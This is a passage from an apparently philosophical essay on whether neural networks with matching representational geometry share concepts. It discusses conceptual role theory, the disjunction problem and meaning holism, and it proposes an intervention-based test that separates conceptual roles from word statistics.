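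One of their reasons is that many words and pictures are not about anything real. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart is close to "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons presumably resemble pictures of serpents, but real dragons didn't cause these similarities. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe how people perceive things more than how things are. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

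These examples count against the claim about fundamental reality, but Huh and colleagues can still defend the weaker claim that networks learn a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. The dragon example also favors conceptual role theory, because two networks can apparently share the concept of a dragon even though it refers to nothing.

Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to the way people experience the world. Words that occur together tend to name things that people experience together, and parts of photographs that occur together tend to show such things. Photographs partly reflect human perception, since cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes detect, usually from about head height. They add that a representation is about something only if that thing helped produce it in the right way. This departs from the premise that role fixes meaning, because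 the same pattern with a different cause could then have a different meaning.

### Finding a concept by its position

In most experiments, the researcher decides which concepts correspond by giving both networks the same inputs. The second premise would have stronger support if relations inside each network were enough to identify a concept's counterpart in the other. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, wrote an algorithm that tries to match concepts across two systems using only the similarities between concepts within each system. In simulations, these similarities could be enough to find the matching concepts, and the algorithm did better when it also had some information from outside the systems.

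In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a system called vec2vec to translate between the vectors of different text embedding models without any paired examples. On text like its training data, the translated vector was closest to the correct one, out of 8,192 candidates, in 82 to 100% of cases. On medical records, this share ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models.

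Matching also works to some extent between images and words. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues aligned a vision model with a language model without paired data and classified 51.1% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Ramidi and Scharp also report Roads and Love's finding that such matching becomes easier as the number of concepts grows.

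A small set of concepts may be too symmetric for position to identify any of them. For example, if three pairs of items sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, one pair at each corner, swapping the vehicles with the fruit leaves every distance unchanged, so you can't tell from the distances which pair is the fruit. A set of thousands of real concepts is unlikely to have such a symmetry.

A more practical problem is that a similarity score averages over all pairs of concepts, so it can hide a mismatch in a single concept. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs, and each concept belongs to only 99 of them, or 2%. If two networks agreed perfectly except that one put "squirrel" in a random place, RSA between them would still be about 0.98. A high score is therefore evidence that most concepts have matching positions. Showing that the networks share the concept of a squirrel requires comparing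 their distances from "squirrel" to every other concept.

### Penguins, birds and opposites

The third premise, that a concept's position is its conceptual role, has more serious problems. Inner products, cosines and distances are symmetric, so "penguin" is as similar to "bird" as "bird" is to "penguin". But "it is a penguin" implies "it is a bird", and not the reverse. Two networks could have the same similarity matrix even if one correctly infers "bird" from "penguin" and the other wrongly infers "penguin" from "bird".

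A defender can reply that a symmetric table may still contain information about direction. Suppose a network represents "bird" as (1, 1, 0) and "penguin" as (1, 1, 1), where the numbers stand for being an animal, having feathers and being unable to fly. The inner product of "bird" with "penguin" is 2, of "bird" with itself 2, and of "penguin" with itself 3. So "penguin" has both attributes of "bird" and one more. A later layer could use this difference to infer "bird" from "penguin" and not the reverse.

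The reply works for this example, but it depends on each attribute being either present or absent. Many studies also scale every representation to length 1, which removes the difference. Even when the information is present, the matrix doesn't determine whether or how a later layer uses it.

Similarity also leaves out what kind of relation two concepts have. Goldstone and Rogosky describe the semantic networks of early computer science, in which each link had a label. "Dog" had an Is-a link to "animal", an Eats link to "bone" and a Has-a link to "paw". A similarity matrix replaces these links with numbers. It might record that "dog" is fairly close to "bone", but not whether dogs eat bone or are made of it.

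Opposites are a particularly difficult case. "Hot" and "cold" fit into many of the same sentences, so a network trained on text may represent them as very similar. Yet one rules out the other, and they call for different actions. Suppose a network represents "hot" as (10, 1), "cold" as (10, −1) and "fire" as (8, 1), where the first number is large because all three words relate to temperature. The cosine between "fire" and "hot" is almost exactly 1, and between "fire" and "cold" it is 0.975. If a second network had the vectors for "hot" and "cold" swapped, these entries in its matrix would differ by less than 0.03, but it might predict that a fire would cool a room.

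Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue more generally in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that things are always similar in some respect, and that it can matter a great deal which one. Dogs are similar to cats, but it is not even roughly true that dogs are cats. A landscape with a hungry tiger in it may look much like one without, and tigers rely on this to hunt. Part of the purpose of thinking, on their view, is to respond very differently to situations that are nearly alike.

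The best response is to give up the idea that overall similarity is the whole of a concept's role. In the example, "hot" and "cold" still differ along a separate direction, and later layers may depend on that difference much more than its size would suggest. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this, since they cite with approval Jeffrey Elman's view that a word's meaning is its effect on other mental states. But the argument then needs evidence about those effects. Matching matrices don't provide it, because two networks can have identical hidden representations and use them to compute different things, as the small linear networks showed.

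### Structure that a network exploits

Philosophers have asked a parallel question about how networks relate to the world. A language model's representations of cities may be arranged much like the cities on a map without representing where the cities are. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that such correspondences are too common to establish what a model represents. For example, the distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but those states would not therefore represent the asteroids.

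Williams requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions. Later processing must respond to the internal relations, and the system's success at its tasks must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. Slight differences in color between neurons fail the first condition because no process in the brain responds to them, even though someone could pair the shades with features of the world.

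Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" tended to produce "Beijing", and adding it for "Somalia" tended to produce "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the vector is at best part of how the model finds capitals.

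The second condition is harder to test because language models' representations correspond to several things at once. If a model's representations of color words are arranged like perceived colors, they probably also match how people use those words in text, and either correspondence could explain the model's success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model whose only task is to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because most people would keep writing that, but the same answer would be wrong for a model whose task is to give true answers.

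Williams decides which task a model has by looking at what its training reinforced. Training to predict the next word rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Further training on human ratings can reward answers for being honest and helpful, so Williams thinks it can give a model the task of respecting the facts. This is plausible for many questions, but the Kraków case shows a weakness. Raters reward answers they believe, and most of them would not have heard about Kraków either. One could equally say that the ratings train a model to agree with the raters.

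Under the exploitation requirement, two networks can have matching geometry without sharing content. One network might rely on the match between its representations and geography, and the other on the match between its representations and word statistics. By Williams's standard, they would represent different things even if their similarity matrices were identical.

Williams also describes how to test whether a model relies on its correspondence to the facts or to word statistics. The two sometimes differ. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". A researcher could adjust the model's representations to better fit the real capitals, then adjust them to better fit the word statistics, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

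Chen, Gan and three co-authors did about half of this in a 2023 experiment. When they pushed models' activations away from a city's true latitude and longitude, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations toward the true position helped only slightly. But they did not try the same with word statistics, so the result does not settle which of the two correspondences matters.

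### What a matching state is about

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to the platonic hypothesis using what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which also arises for the frog whose state might mean "fly or bee". In their version, dogs usually cause a state that a horse in poor light can also cause, so the state might mean either "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Dogs also cause the state through a chain of intermediate causes, such as the pattern of light they reflect, and something has to make the state about the dog rather than the light.

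Suppose two networks both respond to horses in poor light as they do to dogs. Their similarity matrices will agree on these images whether that response means "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Matching matrices may therefore show that two systems organize information in the same way, but they do not determine what the information is about.

A role theorist has a fairly good answer to the disjunction problem. If a network infers "it barks" from the state, and drops the state when better light reveals a mistake, that is a reason to say the state means "dog". But this answer relies on inference and the correction of mistakes, so it supports the link between role and meaning, not the link between geometry and role.

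Landau and Keren make a similar demand. They favor theories on which a state's content depends on its function in the whole system, including how later parts of the system use it, and they recommend tracing the mechanisms inside models to identify that function. They also cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that chance inflates some similarity scores in large models as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. That connection is doubtful, because inflated scores are a measurement flaw and the disjunction problem would remain even if the measurement were perfect.

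Many theories of function refer to history, which raises a well-known puzzle. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" has a brain organized like everyone else's, but neither evolution nor learning shaped it. Landau and Keren favor Nicholas Shea's answer that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from his successes and failures.

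Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the weights of a trained language model, the two models would have the same similarity matrix and go through the same steps on every input. Their representations would mean the same things if role alone fixes meaning, but might not if history matters too. Comparing the models couldn't settle which view is right, because they would have no measurable differences.

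Error is easier to study. Millière and Buckner describe a test for cases where a model wrongly predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. A researcher can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the model's activations, then shift the activations toward "singular". If the model now predicts the right verb, the original mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the subject's number. The test still needs a theory of meaning to define what counts as correct. But if two networks make the same mistakes, and the same correction fixes those mistakes in both, the networks share more than a pattern of similarities.

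### Patterns of use in text as roles

Many of these objections contrast a concept's role with the statistics of words. One can reply that this contrast is false for a model trained on text. The role of "squirrel" in English consists largely of how people go from one sentence containing it to another. Text records those transitions, so a model that has learned the patterns of the text well enough has learned the role. This reply naturally extends Piantadosi and Hill's view that text is a partial record of how people use their concepts.

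The reply is right that a representation can have a conceptual role even if it comes from statistics. People learn words like "quark" mostly from other words too. But the patterns alone are not sufficient, because a table of how often words occur together contains many of the same patterns and can't draw inferences. Even simple counts of how often each number occurs had some of the same periodic structure as trained models' number representations. To support the reply, a model would have to use the patterns to get from premises to conclusions.

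Millière and Buckner raise two further doubts. First, a network might only imitate inferences by producing the sentences that usually come next, without any standard that makes an inference correct or incorrect. Second, Ned Block's original version of the theory required a concept to connect perception with action, and it is not obvious that anything in a model that only reads and writes text does this.

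If roles are patterns of use, a model can be wrong by departing from the pattern, for example by answering "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Poland. But it can't be wrong by repeating a mistake that all writers make, because that mistake is part of the pattern. If meaning came from text alone and Poland moved its capital to Kraków, "Warsaw" would remain the right answer until people started writing something different, whereas most people would say it became false on the day of the move.

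Text alone doesn't determine what words refer to, since two planets could produce the same text about different liquids. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models can inherit reference from a linguistic community. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because their community has a history of using his name, and a model trained on that community's writings may refer to him in much the same way. Some philosophers object that a speaker inherits a name's reference only by intending to use the name as others do. Jessica Pepp replies that mechanical repetition may be enough.

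If reference does pass to models in this way, two models trained on the same text would inherit the same reference even if their representations had nothing in common. Someone who holds this view can say that the models share meanings, but their similar geometry would not be the reason.

If many writers believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, models trained on separate collections of text may both learn that it is. This counts against the idea that models converge because they are learning the truth, but it is compatible with shared meaning, since two people who both make this mistake can still mean the same thing by "capital".

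The difficulty arises when one of the models learns that Sydney is not the capital. If every association is part of a word's role, "Sydney" and "capital" no longer mean quite the same thing in the two models. The corrected model's statement that Sydney is not the capital then does not strictly contradict the other model's statement that it is.

### Similar meanings instead of the same meaning

This is the instability that critics of meaning holism complain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists theories that derive meaning from patterns in text among the routes to holism. If any difference in belief changes meanings, nobody can strictly disagree with anyone else or change their mind, which gives role theorists a good reason to settle for graded similarity. In an example from Goldstone and Rogosky, Joan believes mushrooms grow from spores and John believes they grow from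 seeds. Their concepts of mushrooms differ but are similar enough for Joan to correct him. *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (Pessin, 1995) argues along these lines that holism has, in principle, the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but can avoid them in practice.

Graded similarity also fits the experiments, which never find perfect agreement. The argument's conclusion would then be that two networks have similar meanings, to a degree that might be measurable.

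Fodor and Lepore object that similarity of role presupposes some sameness of meaning, as with "squirrel" and "animal". Fodor adds that requiring the shared beliefs only to be similar in content does not help, because one then has to explain what makes their contents similar, which raises the same problem.

Feeding two networks identical inputs partly answers this objection. Algorithms that match concepts by their relations to one another answer it more fully, because they do not need a researcher to pair the items.

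But Fodor and Lepore deny that such a comparison is about content. Paul Churchland had cited Laakso and Cottrell's color experiments as a decisive answer to them. Fodor and Lepore replied that the dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of a space of meanings would be properties such as being red or being an animal. They argue that two brains can be in similar states without having similar thoughts. In their example, a certain state of some neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to each other, were part of a larger brain, that state might have a different function or none.

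This is logically correct, and it applies to any inference from a small model to a large one. But in a network, one can check whether a state keeps its function. Some steering vectors have similar effects after transfer to another model, so the possibility that Fodor and Lepore describe does not always occur.

They also have a more practical objection. If "dead" meant something similar to being dead, it might apply to a man in a coma on his deathbed, who is still alive. Two models with highly similar concepts of death could agree about nearly everyone and still disagree about this patient. That disagreement would matter most in a hospital, but a single similarity score would hardly reflect it.

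### A test that separates roles from word statistics

The argument would be much stronger with direct evidence that a concept plays the same role in two networks. Researchers could look for this by changing the concept in both networks and comparing which inferences change. To make shared data an unlikely explanation for a match, they should train the networks on collections of text with no documents in common, after removing near-duplicates and translations.

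To test the concept of a whale, researchers would use other animals, such as dogs and salmon, to find the change in activations that turns a model's representation of a mammal into that of a fish. They would then apply this change whenever the model processes the word "whale". They should find the change separately in each model, because a map fitted between the models could itself create agreement. The change should also be equally strong in both models, as measured by how much it disturbs predictions about unrelated matters.

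Next they would ask both models several hundred yes-or-no questions about whales. For question i, the effect of the intervention is

Δᵢ = log odds of "yes" after the change − log odds of "yes" before it.

A correlation between the two models' lists of effects would not be enough, because it could come from word associations. "Fish" often occurs with "chips", so both models might become more willing to agree that people eat whale with chips. To correct for this, researchers would calculate from each model's own training text how much more strongly the words in each question are associated with "fish" than with "mammal". With PMI as the measure, this is

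sᵢ = PMI(words of question i, "fish") − PMI(words of question i, "mammal").

They would then fit a straight line that predicts Δᵢ from sᵢ in each model, and keep only the part that the line fails to predict, rᵢ. The score is the correlation of these remainders between models A and B:

score = corr(rᴬ, rᴮ).

The most useful questions are those on which inference and association lead to different predictions.

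| Question about whales, after the change to "fish" | If the change affects what follows from the concept | If it affects only associated words |
|---|---|---|
| Do they breathe with gills? | "yes" becomes more likely | "yes" becomes more likely |
| Do their hearts have only two chambers? | "yes" becomes more likely | little change |
| Do people eat them with chips? | little change | "yes" becomes more likely |
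| Do they live in the sea? | little change | little change |

Two comparisons would help interpret the score. Researchers could change the whale in one model and an unrelated concept, such as a chair, in the other, which should give a score near zero. They could also compare two models trained on the same text from different seeds, to see how high the score can realistically get. If the models with separate data come close to that level, they share part of the concept's role that simple word associations don't explain. If their similarity matrices agree but the remainders do not, the premise that a concept's position is its role fails for these models.

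Someone who rejects the contrast between roles and statistics will object that a richer statistical analysis of the text could predict the remainders too. It probably could, since a good enough statistical model of text is another language model. The test can therefore only separate roles from the statistics that researchers put into the baseline, so they should try several baselines, from pairs of words up to longer phrases. It also cannot test whether role fixes meaning, since two models trained on the writings of Earth and Twin Earth could get a perfect score.

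Researchers should check the score on concepts whose roles are known to differ before relying on it. They could add invented words to the training text, with sentences like "every dax is a wug" for model A and an equal number like "every wug is a dax" for model B. The two words would then occur together equally often in both training texts, so their PMI would be the same. But when researchers change an object's representation to that of a dax, only model A should classify the object as a wug. If the score is as high for these words as for whales, the test is not measuring roles.
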